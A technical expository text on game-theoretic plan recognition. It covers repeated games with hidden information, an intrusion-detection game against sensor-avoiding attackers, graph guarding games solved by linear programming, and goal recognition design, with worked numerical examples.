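This shortcut depends on the numbers in the lottery game and fails in the hiding game. The general method is approachability, which David Blackwell introduced in 1956 for games whose payoffs are lists of numbers. The observer keeps a running average for each type, one of what the actor would have earned if it were type 1 and one of what it would have earned if it were type 2. The observer can compute both because it knows the payoff tables and sees every move. It also sets a ceiling for each average. The ceilings come from a straight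 line that touches $\text{cav}\,u$ at the prior and lies on or above it everywhere else. The line's height at $p=1$ is the ceiling for type 1, and its height at $p=0$ is the ceiling for type 2. In the hiding game at even odds, the line is level and both ceilings are 1/4.

In each round, the observer measures how far each average is above its ceiling and scales these excesses into weights that add up to one. It then plays its optimal strategy for the average table with those weights. For example, if 20 rounds of the hiding game have produced seven top-lefts and six bottom-rights, the averages are 0.35 and 0.30. Each ceiling is 1/4, so the excesses are 0.10 and 0.05, and the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. The optimal strategy is then to play left with probability 1/3. Whichever row the actor picks next, the expected weighted payoff is 2/9, which is less than 1/4, so the averages tend back towards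 their ceilings. When neither average is above its ceiling, the observer can play anything.

The weights serve as a posterior, but they come from past moves and known payoffs, not from a theory of how the actor behaves. Sorin describes this as making the observer immune to bluffing. The method is closely related to no-regret learning. In the hiding game, Blackwell's bound implies that the actor's expected average payoff over $T$ rounds is at most $1/4 + 2/\sqrt{T}$. The bound is 0.27 after 10,000 rounds, but it takes 64 rounds to fall to 1/2, which the observer could guarantee by tossing a coin every round.

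Sorin mentions another safe strategy, from the original reports, that needs almost no memory. The observer plays optimally for a game of one round, then two rounds, then three, and so on, forgetting everything before each new game. This also brings the actor's average down to $\text{cav}\,u$.

### A limit on recognition

For plan recognition, the theorem sets a ceiling on what watching can achieve. If the actor plays optimally at even odds, an observer who knows its strategy exactly will end up as follows:

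| Game | Actor's payoff if it ignores its type | Long-run value | Final belief in type 1 | Chance of naming the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding game | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 50% |
| Open game | −1/4 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 100% |
| Lottery game | 0 | 1 | 1/4 or 3/4 | 75% |

Neither more data nor a better inference method raises these percentages. Even after a million rounds of the hiding game, the observer can do no better than a coin toss, because the actor's moves contain no information about what the actor is hiding.

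However, an actor that hides its type gives up the use of its secret. The observer in the hiding game loses 1/4 per round, the same as it would lose to an actor who didn't know its own type. High accuracy also doesn't show that the observer is doing well. In the open game, it recognizes the type perfectly but can't benefit from the knowledge, and it would have done better if the actor had hidden its type. Researchers who scored a recognizer on accuracy alone would still rate it highest in that game.

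So far, the observer has been assumed to see every move. If it gets only sensor readings, an actor may be able to act on its type without revealing it, as with the crates in the port, where several plans produced the same readings. Non-revealing play then means that every type produces the same pattern of readings, even if the types act differently. If the observer in the hiding game can't tell whether the actor played top or bottom, each type can play its own good row in every round, and at even odds the actor earns 1/2 per round instead of 1/4. The theorem still holds if $u$ is redefined to allow this kind of play. In *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring*, Perchet (2018) constructs a strategy that holds the actor's payoff as close to $\text{cav}\,u$ as desired, for an observer who sees neither the actor's moves nor its own losses.

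### When the score isn't an average

A defender may care about whether break-ins ever stop, or whether they stay below some rate, rather than about averages. Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025), in *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, study payoffs that depend only on the long run, so changing finitely many rounds makes no difference. They prove that the most the actor can guarantee is still $\text{cav}\,u(p)$, and that it still needs to reveal information only once, at the start. However, the observer's side of the theorem fails.

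In their counterexample, the two sides take turns to choose left or right. The actor's payoff depends on who goes on choosing left for ever, however rarely, and who eventually stops:

| Long-run behaviour | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Observer keeps choosing left | −1 | 2 |
| Observer stops, actor keeps choosing left | −2 | 1 |
| Both stop | 0 | 0 |

When the two types are equally likely, the actor can guarantee an expected payoff of 1/4. If it is type 2, it reveals this with probability 1/2 and then always chooses left, which earns it at least 1. This happens in a quarter of all cases. In the other three quarters, the observer's belief in type 1 rises to 2/3, and the actor always chooses right and earns at least 0 on average.

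Suppose the observer has to fix its strategy in advance and the actor knows that strategy. Both types choose right for a long time, until the actor can forecast almost surely whether the observer will keep choosing left against an opponent who always chooses right. If it will, both types keep choosing right, and the actor averages $(-1+2)/2 = 1/2$. If it won't, type 1 keeps choosing right and earns 0, while type 2 switches to left for good and earns at least 1, so the actor averages at least 1/2. The observer therefore can't guarantee a loss below 1/2, but it can guarantee a loss of no more than 1/2 by always choosing right.

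The game has no value because its two bounds, 1/4 and 1/2, differ. The observer can hold the actor down to 1/4 only if it knows the actor's strategy and can track its own posterior, which brings back the circular reasoning that the minimax theorem was supposed to remove. Castellon Koltun and colleagues get the same two numbers when "keeps choosing left" means choosing left in more than 10 percent of rounds, so the example doesn't depend on moves too rare to notice.

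### From many rounds to one journey

An actor walking to a single goal is playing a rather different game, but the splitting lemma still applies because the lemma concerns a single choice. Whatever mix of routes the actor uses, the observer's posteriors average to the prior, and an actor with enough routes can produce any set of posteriors that averages to the prior.

The long-run value is less useful here because a journey ends. In the last round the actor should use everything it knows, since it has no future rounds to protect. In a hiding game of $T$ rounds, it can ignore its type until the final round and then play its good row, which earns $(T-1)/4 + 1/2$ in total. If there is only one round, it earns 1/2, twice the long-run value. Renault shows that the average value never rises as rounds are added and never falls below $\text{cav}\,u$. In the hiding game at even odds, it exceeds $\text{cav}\,u$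 by at most $1/\sqrt{T}$, but this bound is too loose to be useful to the observer for 16 rounds or fewer. For games that short, it is better to compute the value directly, for instance by linear programming. An attack that pays off only on arrival is close to a one-round game, because an observer who recognizes the target on the final step is too late to act on it.

How much extra the actor can gain before the observer learns its secret also depends on how little it can reveal at a time. *On Repeated Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information and Asymptotically Bounded Values* (Sandomirskiy, 2015) discusses a trader who knows an asset's value and trades repeatedly with someone who doesn't. If prices can vary by any amount, the informed trader can profit from tiny adjustments that reveal very little, and its total gain grows with the square root of the number of trades. But if prices have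 a smallest unit, every profitable adjustment reveals a lot, and the total gain stays bounded however long trading continues.

Movement causes a deeper problem, because actors bound for different places must eventually separate, even on an ambiguous route. No journey is therefore non-revealing from start to finish, whereas in the repeated game both types can play the same rows for ever. Perchet sets $u$ to minus infinity wherever non-revealing play is impossible. The payoff table can include the loss from a feint, as it did in the feint game, but Aumann and Maschler's table never changes, while on a map the loss from the next detour depends on the detours already taken.

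Some later theorems allow the situation to change with the players' moves. Vieille, Solan and Rosenberg, in *Stochastic Games with a Single Controller and Incomplete Information*, prove that such a game has a value if the informed player alone controls the changes. The two sides' guarantees may differ if the uninformed player controls them. *The value of Repeated Games with an informed controller* (2008) treats a wider class that includes the games controlled by the informed player. An actor who moves among fixed guards controls the changes alone, since only its own steps change its position. If the guards move too, both sides control the changes, and neither result settles whether the game has a value.

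The secret may also change, as when an attacker picks a new target halfway through a campaign. Ashkenazi-Golan, Rainer and Solan (2019), in *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, let the type switch at random, at rates that both sides know. The observer's belief then drifts even when the actor reveals nothing, because the type may have changed since the last evidence. In general, a single lottery at the start is no longer enough. The actor may have to alternate between periods of revealing nothing and periods of revealing just enough to keep the observer's belief out of the range where hiding gives a low payoff.

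## An intrusion detector against an attacker who avoids detection

In Aumann and Maschler's basic model, the observer sees every move, so the actor can keep its secret only by not acting on it. In this section, the observer is an intrusion detector and the actor is an attacker in a computer network. The attacker can also hide its plan by building it from actions that the detector recognizes less reliably. The detector can tune its sensors to one kind of traffic, but it then recognizes other kinds less reliably.

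### Models that leave out avoidance

Geib and Goldman, whose program inferred an unseen clean-up from deleted log files, also consider intruders with more than one goal. Suppose a monitor reports that someone has gained full control of a machine and altered a web page. No single goal in the program's plan library needs both actions, so the intruder is very probably pursuing two goals. Geib and Goldman add that a port scan is easier to hide than a denial-of-service attack, which floods a machine with traffic, and that the program could easily include each action's chance of going unnoticed. But the program would still treat missed actions as accidents, even though an attacker who knows those chances has a reason to scan more and flood less.

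Braynov's *Adversarial planning and plan recognition* (2006) treats the attacker's decision as part of a game. As Lisý and colleagues describe it, the attacker moves through an attack graph, a map of the steps from one foothold in a network to the next, and tries to reach one of a few targets. The observer removes one edge of the graph per move. Braynov argues that rational players would play a Nash equilibrium, but reports no experiments. A separate plan recognition program plugs into the game and makes the observer's inferences. If that program's method is fixed, an attacker who knows it can plan around it.

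A later project computes the attacker's behaviour instead of assuming it. *A Generative Game-Theoretic Framework for Adversarial Plan Recognition* (Le Guillarme, Mouaddib and colleagues, 2015) simulates a Red force that wants to destroy one of six targets and a Blue force that tries to eliminate Red first. For each target, the program solves a separate zero-sum game in which both forces see everything. This gives Red's equilibrium strategy for that target and Blue's best response. Blue then uses Bayes' rule to compare Red's moves with the six strategies. However, each game contains only one target, so Blue already knows Red's goal and Red has nothing to hide. Le Guillarme and colleagues leave deception and concealment to future work.

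Blue sometimes failed to recognize even this open attacker's goal in time. When Blue waited until it was certain before responding, it always recognized the goal before Red reached it for four of the targets. For the other two, where Red's best strategies resemble those for other targets, it did so in only 42 and 18 percent of runs. Responding at once to the most likely goal raised these figures to 76 and 80 percent and protected the targets better on average than waiting did.

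### The rules of the recognition game

Lisý and colleagues make avoidance part of the game itself. The game has five ingredients, which both sides know:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the main experiment |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ | The attacker's actions | 12, such as scans and password guessing |
| $P$ | Plans, the legal sequences of actions | Over 150,000 |
| $g$ | The payoff of each plan if nobody observes it | 0 to 120 |
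| $D$ | The detector's settings | 3 |
| $m$ | A confusion matrix for each setting: the probability of each reading, given each action | 90, 60 or 30 percent correct on the class that the setting suits |

The three classes are actions that produce a high, medium or low volume of traffic. The detector recognizes high-volume actions best, at 90 percent, and low-volume actions worst, at 30 percent, even with the right setting.

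At each step, the attacker takes the next action of its plan while the detector picks a setting. Chance then draws a reading from the confusion matrix, and the reading may name the wrong action. The attacker never learns the setting, the reading or whether the detector has caught it. The detector knows its own settings and readings, but not which readings are correct. When the plan is complete, the attacker earns

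$$u = \frac{g(\text{plan})}{1 + \text{number of actions correctly observed}}$$

and the detector loses the same amount. A plan worth 90 therefore earns 90 if it goes unseen, 45 after one correct reading and 30 after two.

Two plans from the experiment show what the attacker has to weigh. They are identical except that one ends with an extra step, fingerprinting, which identifies the software on a machine. The shorter plan is worth 78 and the longer one 86. If the detector has recognized nothing so far, the extra step leaves the attacker with 86 if it goes unseen and 43 if it doesn't. With a probability $q$ of being recognized, it is worth taking only if

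$$86(1-q) + 43q > 78, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q < 0.19$$

If the detector has already recognized one earlier action, the limit rises to 0.28, because the attacker has less left to lose. The low-volume setting recognizes fingerprinting with probability 0.30, so the extra step is not worth the risk in either case. But a detector that always uses this setting will miss more of the noisy actions, so the attacker can switch to those.

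The payoff formula omits much that matters to a real defender. It doesn't penalize false alarms, and it values a correct reading on the last step as much as one on the first, when there may still be time to stop the attack. Lisý and colleagues point out that their method works with other formulas. Le Guillarme and colleagues correctly object that the observer in this game can only watch. They also say that the game doesn't handle simultaneous decisions, but this is wrong because both sides choose at the same time in every step.

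### Two smaller trees in place of one

The game tree branches at every decision and chance event, so it grows very fast. In a ten-step game with five actions, five settings and five possible readings, each step multiplies the number of possible histories by $5 \times 5 \times 5 = 125$, giving $125^{10}$, or about $9 \times 10^{20}$, by the end. A linear program could solve the game exactly, but its size grows with the tree.

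The players can't tell most of these histories apart. The attacker knows only its own actions, which have $5^{10}$ possible sequences, just under ten million. The detector knows its settings and readings, which have $25^{10}$, or about $10^{14}$. Lisý and colleagues therefore store a separate tree for each side, called a signal tree, in which each node represents everything that side knows at that point. A player can't base a decision on anything else, so these smaller trees can represent every strategy that the full tree can. Combining one branch from each tree gives a complete history, whose payoff the program calculates from the formula when needed.

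The detector's tree is still too big to search completely, so the program samples it. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method well known from programs that play Go, which plays many simulated games and gradually concentrates on the moves that do well. Here it grows both trees at once. Each simulated attack has three steps:

1. The program walks down the attacker's tree, choosing actions by a rule that favours what has paid off so far but keeps trying the alternatives. Where the stored tree ends, it adds a new layer and completes the plan at random.
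2. It walks down the detector's tree, choosing settings by the same kind of rule. After each choice it draws a reading from the confusion matrix, using the action that the simulated attacker actually took, and follows the branch for that reading.
3. It computes the payoff and updates the statistics of every node it visited in both trees.

If the simulated detector neglects noisy actions, simulated attacks that use them score higher and become more common. The detector's high-volume setting then does better, and the program chooses it more often. Each side's strategy is based on how often it made each choice over the whole run, not on its latest choices. This is also how strategies are found in fictitious play, where each side repeatedly responds to the other's past choices.

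In *Game-theoretic approach to network intrusion detection*, a presentation from the same project, Pechoucek, Bartos and colleagues note that the standard rule for choosing moves in games like Go does not produce good solutions when players move simultaneously. They use Exp3.1, which picks moves at random with probabilities that depend on past payoffs. Its average regret, meaning how much less it earns than the best single action would have, shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ trials. When both sides use it in a one-step zero-sum game, the overall frequencies of their moves approach a Nash equilibrium.

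### Following the attacker through unreliable readings

During a real attack, the program keeps searching by running more simulated attacks after each step. The detector always knows its own position in its tree, but it has to estimate the attacker's. It keeps a list of the $k$ most probable positions and updates their probabilities with Bayes' rule. The confusion matrix gives the probability of the reading given each action, and the search gives the probability that a rational attacker would take that action then. An ordinary recognizer has to assume the second probability, but here it comes from the attacker's side of the game.

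The result can differ from the sensor reading. Suppose the search gives fingerprinting a probability of 90 percent and a web attack 10 percent. Both are low-volume actions, and the detector, on its low-volume setting, reports a web attack. This setting identifies a web attack correctly 30 percent of the time. It mistakes fingerprinting for a web attack 6.4 percent of the time, because its errors are spread evenly over the other eleven actions. The weights are then $0.9 \times 0.064 = 0.057$ for fingerprinting and $0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.03$ for a web attack, so fingerprinting is still more likely, with a probability of 66 percent.

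This inference is sound for an attacker who plays the computed strategy, but other attackers can exploit it. Once a position drops off the list, the detector never considers its continuations again. The renewed search also assumes the current probabilities are correct, so it prepares the detector for attackers who reach those positions that often. A real attacker may have chosen its first moves because the search rated them unlikely. The observer in the lottery game ran the same risk when it relied on knowing the actor's lottery. An equilibrium strategy for the whole game would hold up against any first moves, but recomputing the strategy from the latest beliefs can lose that guarantee.

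### Equally good plans are not equally likely

Lisý and colleagues use a small example to show how their approach differs from earlier ones. Plans A, B and C have expected payoffs of 9, 9 and 7 for the attacker, and their probabilities based on the observations alone are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. A recognizer that starts with equal priors picks C. An earlier method by Mao and Gratch multiplies the probabilities by the payoffs, which gives 1.8, 2.7 and 3.5, and also picks C. Lisý and colleagues argue that a rational attacker would never choose C. They give A and B the same prior because their payoffs are equal, then pick B because it is more likely than A given the observations.

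They are right to drop C, provided that the payoffs are those the attacker expects in equilibrium. But A and B needn't have the same prior. A one-step game, made up for this purpose, fits all the numbers in the example:

| Plan | Payoff if unobserved | Setting 1 recognizes it | Setting 2 recognizes it | Expected payoff against setting 1 | Expected payoff against setting 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
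| A | 10 | 40% | never | 8 | 10 |
| B | 12 | never | always | 12 | 6 |
| C | 8 | 50% | never | 6 | 8 |

If the detector uses each setting half the time, A and B both earn 9 and C earns 7. As in the feint game, a player's mix of equally good choices then depends on the other side's incentives, here the detector's incentive to change settings. If the attacker uses A with probability $x$ and B otherwise, the detector expects to lose $8x + 12(1-x)$ with setting 1 and $10x + 6(1-x)$ with setting 2. These are equal when

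$$12 - 4x = 6 + 4x, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{3}{4}$$

An attacker who used A and B equally often would do worse, because the detector could then always use setting 2 and lose only 8.

Suppose the detector uses setting 1 and gets the reading "C". As in the original example, this setting produces that reading for 20 percent of A attacks, 30 percent of B attacks and 50 percent of C attacks. The weight for A is $0.75 \times 0.2 = 0.15$, and for B it is $0.25 \times 0.3 = 0.075$. The attacker is therefore twice as likely to have used A as B, although B would have been more likely with equal priors on A and B.

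The mistake is only in the illustration. In the program, the probabilities come from how often the simulated attackers take each action, so equally good plans can have different priors.

### Results on simulated and recorded attacks

To get attack plans that a rational attacker might use in their experiment, Lisý and colleagues ran the search for ten minutes and took five plans that it selected often. The first made up 30 percent of the simulated attacks and the fifth a little over 1 percent, although the fifth would have earned the most if nobody had observed it. In the third plan, the attacker emails malware to people inside a private network and takes over some of their machines. The attacker then uses those machines to scan for a server that runs a particular service and find out the service's version.

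The detector faced each plan 200 times, with two minutes of computation per step, which was usually enough to simulate more than ten million attacks. Overall, the attacker earned significantly less against this detector than against one that kept to a single setting or picked settings at random. The detector did only slightly worse than a benchmark that knew the attacker's plan and used the best setting for every action. It did very well against the first two plans and worst against the fifth. Lisý and colleagues had expected this because the later plans are more likely to be irrational.

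Some of this advantage may come from the correction by Bayes' rule rather than from the choice of settings. The program scored the detector on its best guess at each action after that correction, but it scored the benchmarks on their raw readings. Lisý and colleagues did not test a fixed setting with the same correction, which would have shown how much the choice of settings contributes.

The detector ranked the attacker's true plan first in 38.6 percent of runs, and the plan's median rank was 5. Lisý and colleagues call this promising because there were more than 150,000 candidate plans. But the attacker used only five of them, each equally often, so a detector that ignored its sensors and always named the same one of those five would have been right in 20 percent of runs, about half as often. The payoff formula rewards the detector for recognizing actions, not for naming the plan, so it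 could have played well despite its modest score.

Pechoucek and colleagues also report a test on real network data containing one real attack and ten simulated ones. The detector could choose among 22 classifiers, programs that label the traffic, and the attacker had 13 basic actions. The attacker's average payoffs were:

| How the detector chose its classifier | Attacker's mean payoff |
|---|---|
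| Best choice in hindsight | 36.17 |
| Recognition game | 38.68 |
| At random | 41.48 |
| Original system, without strategic reasoning | 41.99 |
| Worst choice in hindsight | 47.88 |

The recognition game closed about half of the gap between random choice and the best possible choice. With no detection, the attacks would have earned 95 on average. Even the worst classifiers halved that, and strategic reasoning took off a few more points. The test was also easier than real monitoring. The researchers marked the five-minute periods that contained an attacker's action, so the detector didn't have to determine whether an attack was under way.

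### No attacker trained against the detector

Lisý and colleagues based their search on the hypothesis that it converges to a Nash equilibrium, but acknowledge that they had no full proof. The later proofs cover an easier class of games. In *Convergence of Monte Carlo Tree Search in Simultaneous Move Games*, Lisý, Kovařík and colleagues (2013) prove convergence to an approximate equilibrium for zero-sum games in which the players move at the same time but otherwise see everything. The proof requires a selection rule that explores enough and is nearly Hannan consistent, meaning that in the long run it does almost as well as the best single action in hindsight.

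Kovařík and Lisý (2020) show in *Analysis of Hannan Consistent Selection for Monte Carlo Tree Search* that Hannan consistency alone does not guarantee convergence if the selection rule works directly on the observed payoffs. Averaging over the two players' joint actions guarantees convergence, but slows it in their experiments. They also identify an additional property that guarantees convergence without averaging, and find in experiments that the common rules have it. These results do not establish convergence in the recognition game, where the players never see each other's moves.

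Even without a proof, one could test the detector against an attacker designed to beat it. The five test plans instead came from the same search that shaped the detector's expectations, so the detector was well prepared for them. The search also counted an action as observed only when the raw reading was correct, whereas the finished detector corrects its readings. The test plans are therefore good at avoiding the sensors, but perhaps not the detector's inference from the sensor readings.

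Since the attacker learns nothing during the game, its best response to any finished detector is simply the single plan with the highest average payoff. At two minutes per step, a five-step attack takes ten minutes, so a brute-force search that ran 150,000 such attacks once each would take nearly three years on the single-threaded program. But an attacker doesn't need the best plan. If a search of a few hundred promising plans found one with a higher payoff than any of the five test plans, the detector's guarantee would be worse than its test results suggest.

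## Guarding targets on a graph, and changing the graph to expose the attacker

Lisý and colleagues had no proven guarantee for their detector. Ang and colleagues study a simpler game, in which the attacker walks through a graph in full view and the defender considers only the attacker's current position, not its route. A computer can solve this game exactly, and the resulting strategy has a guarantee that holds against any attacker in the model. Ang and colleagues left open whether a defender who remembers the route could guarantee a better result, and a small example below shows that this is sometimes possible.

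### The guarding game

A graph is a set of places, called nodes, joined by edges. The attacker starts at a known node and wants to reach one target. Chance draws the target from a list, with probabilities that both sides know, and only the attacker learns the result. In each step, the attacker moves to a neighbouring node while the defender picks one target to protect. The defender sees every move, but the attacker never sees which target the defender picked. The game ends when the attacker reaches its own target. It is zero-sum, with these payoffs:

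| Event | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|
| The attacker takes a step | $d$ |
| The defender protects the true target during that step | a further $q$ |
| The attacker reaches its target | $-u$ |

The attacker therefore wants a short route that doesn't reveal its target early. The defender earns $q$ for each step it protects the correct target, because an attack does less damage if the defender has had longer to prepare.

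The amount $u$ may differ between targets, but it does not affect how either side should play, because a rational attacker always completes its attack and $u$ is lost whatever the defender does. If $q$ is the same for a power station and a bus shelter, the defender has no reason to favour the power station, however large its $u$. Giving the power station a higher $q$ would correct this, and the method below would still work.

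This small, made-up graph shows how the game works. The attacker starts at S and is equally likely to want T1 or T2.

| From | The attacker can move to |
|---|---|
| S | A or B |
| A | T1 or C |
| B | T2 or C |
| C | T1 or T2 |

Let $d = u = 0$ and $q = 10$. The direct routes are S–A–T1 and S–B–T2. An attacker can also start towards the wrong target and then cross over through C, which takes one more step.

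Suppose the defender always protects T1 when the attacker is at A and T2 when it is at B, and tosses a coin at S and C. An attacker who goes direct then loses 5 on average at S and 10 at the next node, 15 in total. An attacker who takes the detour loses 5 at S, nothing at the next node and 5 at C, so only 10. Tossing a coin everywhere is no better for the defender, because attackers then go direct and lose 5 in each of two steps. The best compromise is to protect the nearer target at A and B with probability 3/4, which makes the two routes equally costly:

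$$\text{direct: } 10\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac34\right) = 12.5, \qquad \text{detour: } 10\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac12\right) = 12.5$$

### The linear program

Ang and colleagues find this compromise for any graph with a linear program, which maximizes a weighted sum of unknowns under constraints that are also weighted sums. There are two kinds of unknown. $f_i(s)$ is the probability that the defender protects target $i$ when the attacker is at node $s$. $V(\theta, s)$ is what the defender can still expect to earn from an attacker at $s$ whose target is $\theta$. With $P(\theta)$ for the prior and $s_0$ for the starting node, the program is

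$$\text{maximize} \quad \sum_\theta P(\theta)\, V(\theta, s_0)$$

subject to

$$V(\theta, s) \le d + q\, f_\theta(s) - u_\theta\,[\,j = \theta\,] + V(\theta, j)$$

$$V(\theta, \theta) = 0, \qquad \sum_i f_i(s) = 1, \qquad f_i(s) \ge 0$$

where $[\,j = \theta\,]$ is 1 if the move reaches the target and 0 otherwise.

The sum being maximized is the defender's expected payoff from the whole game, averaged over the possible targets.

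The inequality applies to every target $\theta$, every node $s$ other than $\theta$, and every neighbour $j$ of $s$. Its right-hand side is the defender's expected payoff if the attacker moves from $s$ to $j$, which is the payoff from this step plus everything the defender can still earn from $j$ onwards. $V(\theta, s)$ can't exceed this amount for any neighbour, which amounts to assuming that the attacker always makes its best move, the one that is worst for the defender.

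The condition $V(\theta,\theta)=0$ means that the game ends at the target. The remaining conditions make the $f_i(s)$ proper probabilities, so the defender protects exactly one target at a time.

In the example, the solution gives $V(\text{T1}, \text{C}) = 5$. From B, an attacker heading for T1 loses another 2.5 before reaching C, so $V(\text{T1}, \text{B}) = 7.5$. At A it can go straight to T1 and lose 7.5, so $V(\text{T1}, \text{A})$ is also 7.5. Adding the 5 lost at S gives the 12.5 found above.

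The program is linear only because the defender's choices don't affect where the attacker goes next. If the defender could shut a door just as the attacker reached it, the chance of getting to $j$ would depend on the defender's probabilities, and the program would multiply one unknown by another. A 6-by-6 grid with two targets needs only 72 probabilities and 72 values, whereas a strategy that used the attacker's whole route would need a separate choice for every possible route.

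### The attacker's strategy as a flow

Every linear program has a dual, a second program built from the same numbers. If the first program maximizes, the dual minimizes, and both have the same optimal value. In this game, the dual gives the attacker's strategy. Each unknown $\lambda^\theta_{s,j}$ is the probability that the attacker both has target $\theta$ and takes the edge from $s$ to $j$.

These probabilities behave like flows of water, one for each type of attacker. An amount $P(\theta)$ of type $\theta$ enters at the starting node and drains away only at $\theta$. At every node in between, as much of each type flows out as flows in. Leaving aside $d$ and $u$, the defender does best at each node by protecting the target of whichever type has the largest flow through it. The attacker therefore chooses the flows that minimize

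$$q \sum_s \max_\theta \sum_j \lambda^\theta_{s,j}$$

This formula shows what the attacker gains from ambiguity. If two equally likely attacker types pass through separate nodes, the defender can protect the right target at both and earns $q$ on average. If they pass through the same node, the defender can protect only one of the two targets, and its average falls to $q/2$. A detour to a shared node is worthwhile if the attacker gains more from the ambiguity than it loses by taking the extra steps.

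In the example, each type tosses a coin between its direct route and the detour:

| Node | Flow of attackers bound for T1 | Flow of attackers bound for T2 | Defender's expected earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5 |
| A | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2.5 |
| B | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2.5 |
| C | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2.5 |

The total is 12.5, as it should be. The two flows are equal at every node, so a defender who knows this strategy but sees only the attacker's current position always has a 50–50 posterior.

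The attacker plays the flow as a strategy by choosing an edge at each node with probability proportional to its own type's flow along that edge. An attacker at A who wants T1 goes straight there, and one who wants T2 goes to C.

### What the defender is guaranteed

Suppose the defender plays the program's strategy and the attacker knows it. Each step from $s$ then costs an attacker bound for $\theta$ an expected

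$$d + q\, f_\theta(s)$$

The attacker then has to find the lowest-cost path from the start to its target, which is an ordinary shortest-path problem with these costs in place of distances. Because no cost is negative, walking in circles never helps. The costs ahead also don't depend on how the attacker reached its current node, so remembering its past moves gives it no advantage.

Ang and colleagues conclude that no attacker can push the defender below the program's value, even if the attacker uses its full history. Seeing the defender's earlier choices wouldn't help the attacker either, because the defender makes a new random draw at every step.

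The guarantee is an average over the possible targets, so it depends on the prior. If the prior is wrong, the defender is still guaranteed at least $V(\theta, s_0)$ against an attacker heading for $\theta$. That value may be low for a target the defender considered unlikely, because the program gives such targets little weight. In the example both values are 12.5, so an error in the prior would not lower the guarantee.

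### What the defender loses by ignoring the route

Ang and colleagues call a strategy stationary if it depends only on the attacker's current position (and, for the attacker, on its target). Stationary strategies are provably good enough when both sides know the target. They could not say whether this holds for the defender when the target is secret, but they expected stationary strategies to be at least good approximations because an attacker's location reveals a lot about its intentions.

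The example graph shows that stationary strategies are not always enough. Attackers bound for the two targets pass through C equally often, so a defender who sees only that the attacker is at C can do no better than guess. But an attacker who got there from A has just passed up an edge that leads straight to T1, so it presumably wants T2. A defender who remembers the previous node can use the following strategy:

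| Attacker's position | Target to protect |
|---|---|
| S | T1 or T2, by tossing a coin |
| A | T1 |
| B | T2 |
| C, reached from A | T2 |
| C, reached from B | T1 |

The attacker now loses $5 + 10 = 15$ on the direct route. It also loses $5 + 0 + 10 = 15$ on the detour, because it loses at C what it saved one step earlier. No defender can guarantee more than 15, since attackers can always go direct, and the defender then earns 5 on average at S and at most 10 at the next node. By ignoring the route, this defender therefore gets a sixth less than it could have secured. The defender's shortfall shrinks as $d$ rises, and disappears at $d = 5$ because the attacker then loses too much on the extra step to benefit from the detour.

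The same linear program can find the better strategy if C is split into two nodes, one for attackers who came from A and one for those who came from B. More generally, splitting nodes by the route taken gives the defender as much memory as it wants, and the guarantee still holds. But the graph soon becomes too large. With four possible moves at each node, there are about a million ten-step routes.

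Researchers have found simpler ways to use the attacker's past movements in related games. Rostobaya and colleagues derive an equilibrium strategy for a two-target game that requires the defender to remember only the attacker's smallest distance so far from one of the targets. In the game of Bernardini and colleagues, the defender uses the attacker's whole route to decide when and where to commit its resources.

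### Redesigning the building

The people who guard a building may also control its layout. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, ask how to change an environment so that people moving through it reveal their goals sooner. They measure the problem with worst-case distinctiveness, which is the greatest number of steps an agent can take while its path could still be the start of a shortest route to more than one goal.

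Keren and colleagues give the example of an airport hall with one entrance and two gates, one for domestic and one for international flights. Each gate is six steps from the entrance, four forward and two to the side. A passenger can walk straight ahead for four steps before turning towards a gate, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4. A single barrier directly in front of the entrance forces everyone to turn left or right at once, which reduces it to 0. The barrier doesn't make either route longer, a condition they set for every change so that honest passengers don't suffer.

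To find such barriers, their program first looks for the longest stretch that shortest routes to two different goals have in common. Blocking a move elsewhere would leave that stretch intact, so the program tries blocking only the moves on the shortest routes that share it. If the figure is still above zero, it repeats the search on the altered layout. Keren and colleagues tested the program on navigation, delivery and block-stacking problems, with a 30-minute limit on each. The program found an improvement in 9 to 47 percent of problems, depending on the domain. Many of the others may have had nothing to improve, since blocking a move helps only when a goal has another equally short route.

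This assumes that agents take shortest routes. In a later survey, also called *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas show how the airport barrier fails when a passenger is willing to take four extra steps. A passenger who wants the left gate can turn right at the barrier, walk all the way to the right gate, and only then cross the hall. The observer was supposed to know the passenger's goal after one step, but instead has it wrong for six steps. They suggest a longer barrier for this case.

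A designer can also plan for actors who take up to a fixed number of extra steps, but then has to guess that number. In a game, the payoffs determine the number, because the attacker takes a detour only if it gains more from confusing the observer than it loses by taking the extra steps.

Worst-case distinctiveness can be misleading. On the small graph with A, B and C, it is 0, the best possible score, because the shortest routes to T1 and T2 separate at the first step. But the score depends only on shortest routes, so it misses the detours through C. Strategic attackers can use those detours to keep a defender who looks only at their position at 50–50 between T1 and T2 until they reach their target.

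### Blocking edges before the game

In the second model of Ang and colleagues, the defender may block up to $K$ edges before the attacker sets out. The two sides then play the guarding game on the altered graph. Blocking an edge either removes it or reduces the attacker's payoff by a penalty $F$ for crossing it. Since the game is zero-sum, the penalty raises the defender's payoff by the same amount.

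To choose the edges, Ang and colleagues add a variable $z(s,j)$ for each edge, equal to 1 if the defender blocks it and 0 if not. The main inequality becomes

$$V(\theta, s) \le d + q\, f_\theta(s) - u_\theta\,[\,j = \theta\,] + V(\theta, j) + F\, z(s,j)$$

with the extra condition that the $z(s,j)$ sum to at most $K$. If $F$ is large enough, no rational attacker crosses a blocked edge, and blocking it amounts to removing it.

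In the small graph, blocking the edge from C to T1 raises the value of the position-only game from 12.5 to 15. An attacker at C must now be heading for T2, so the defender can protect T2 without remembering how the attacker reached C. The worst-case distinctiveness is 0 both before and after the change, so a designer relying on that measure would see no reason to block the edge.

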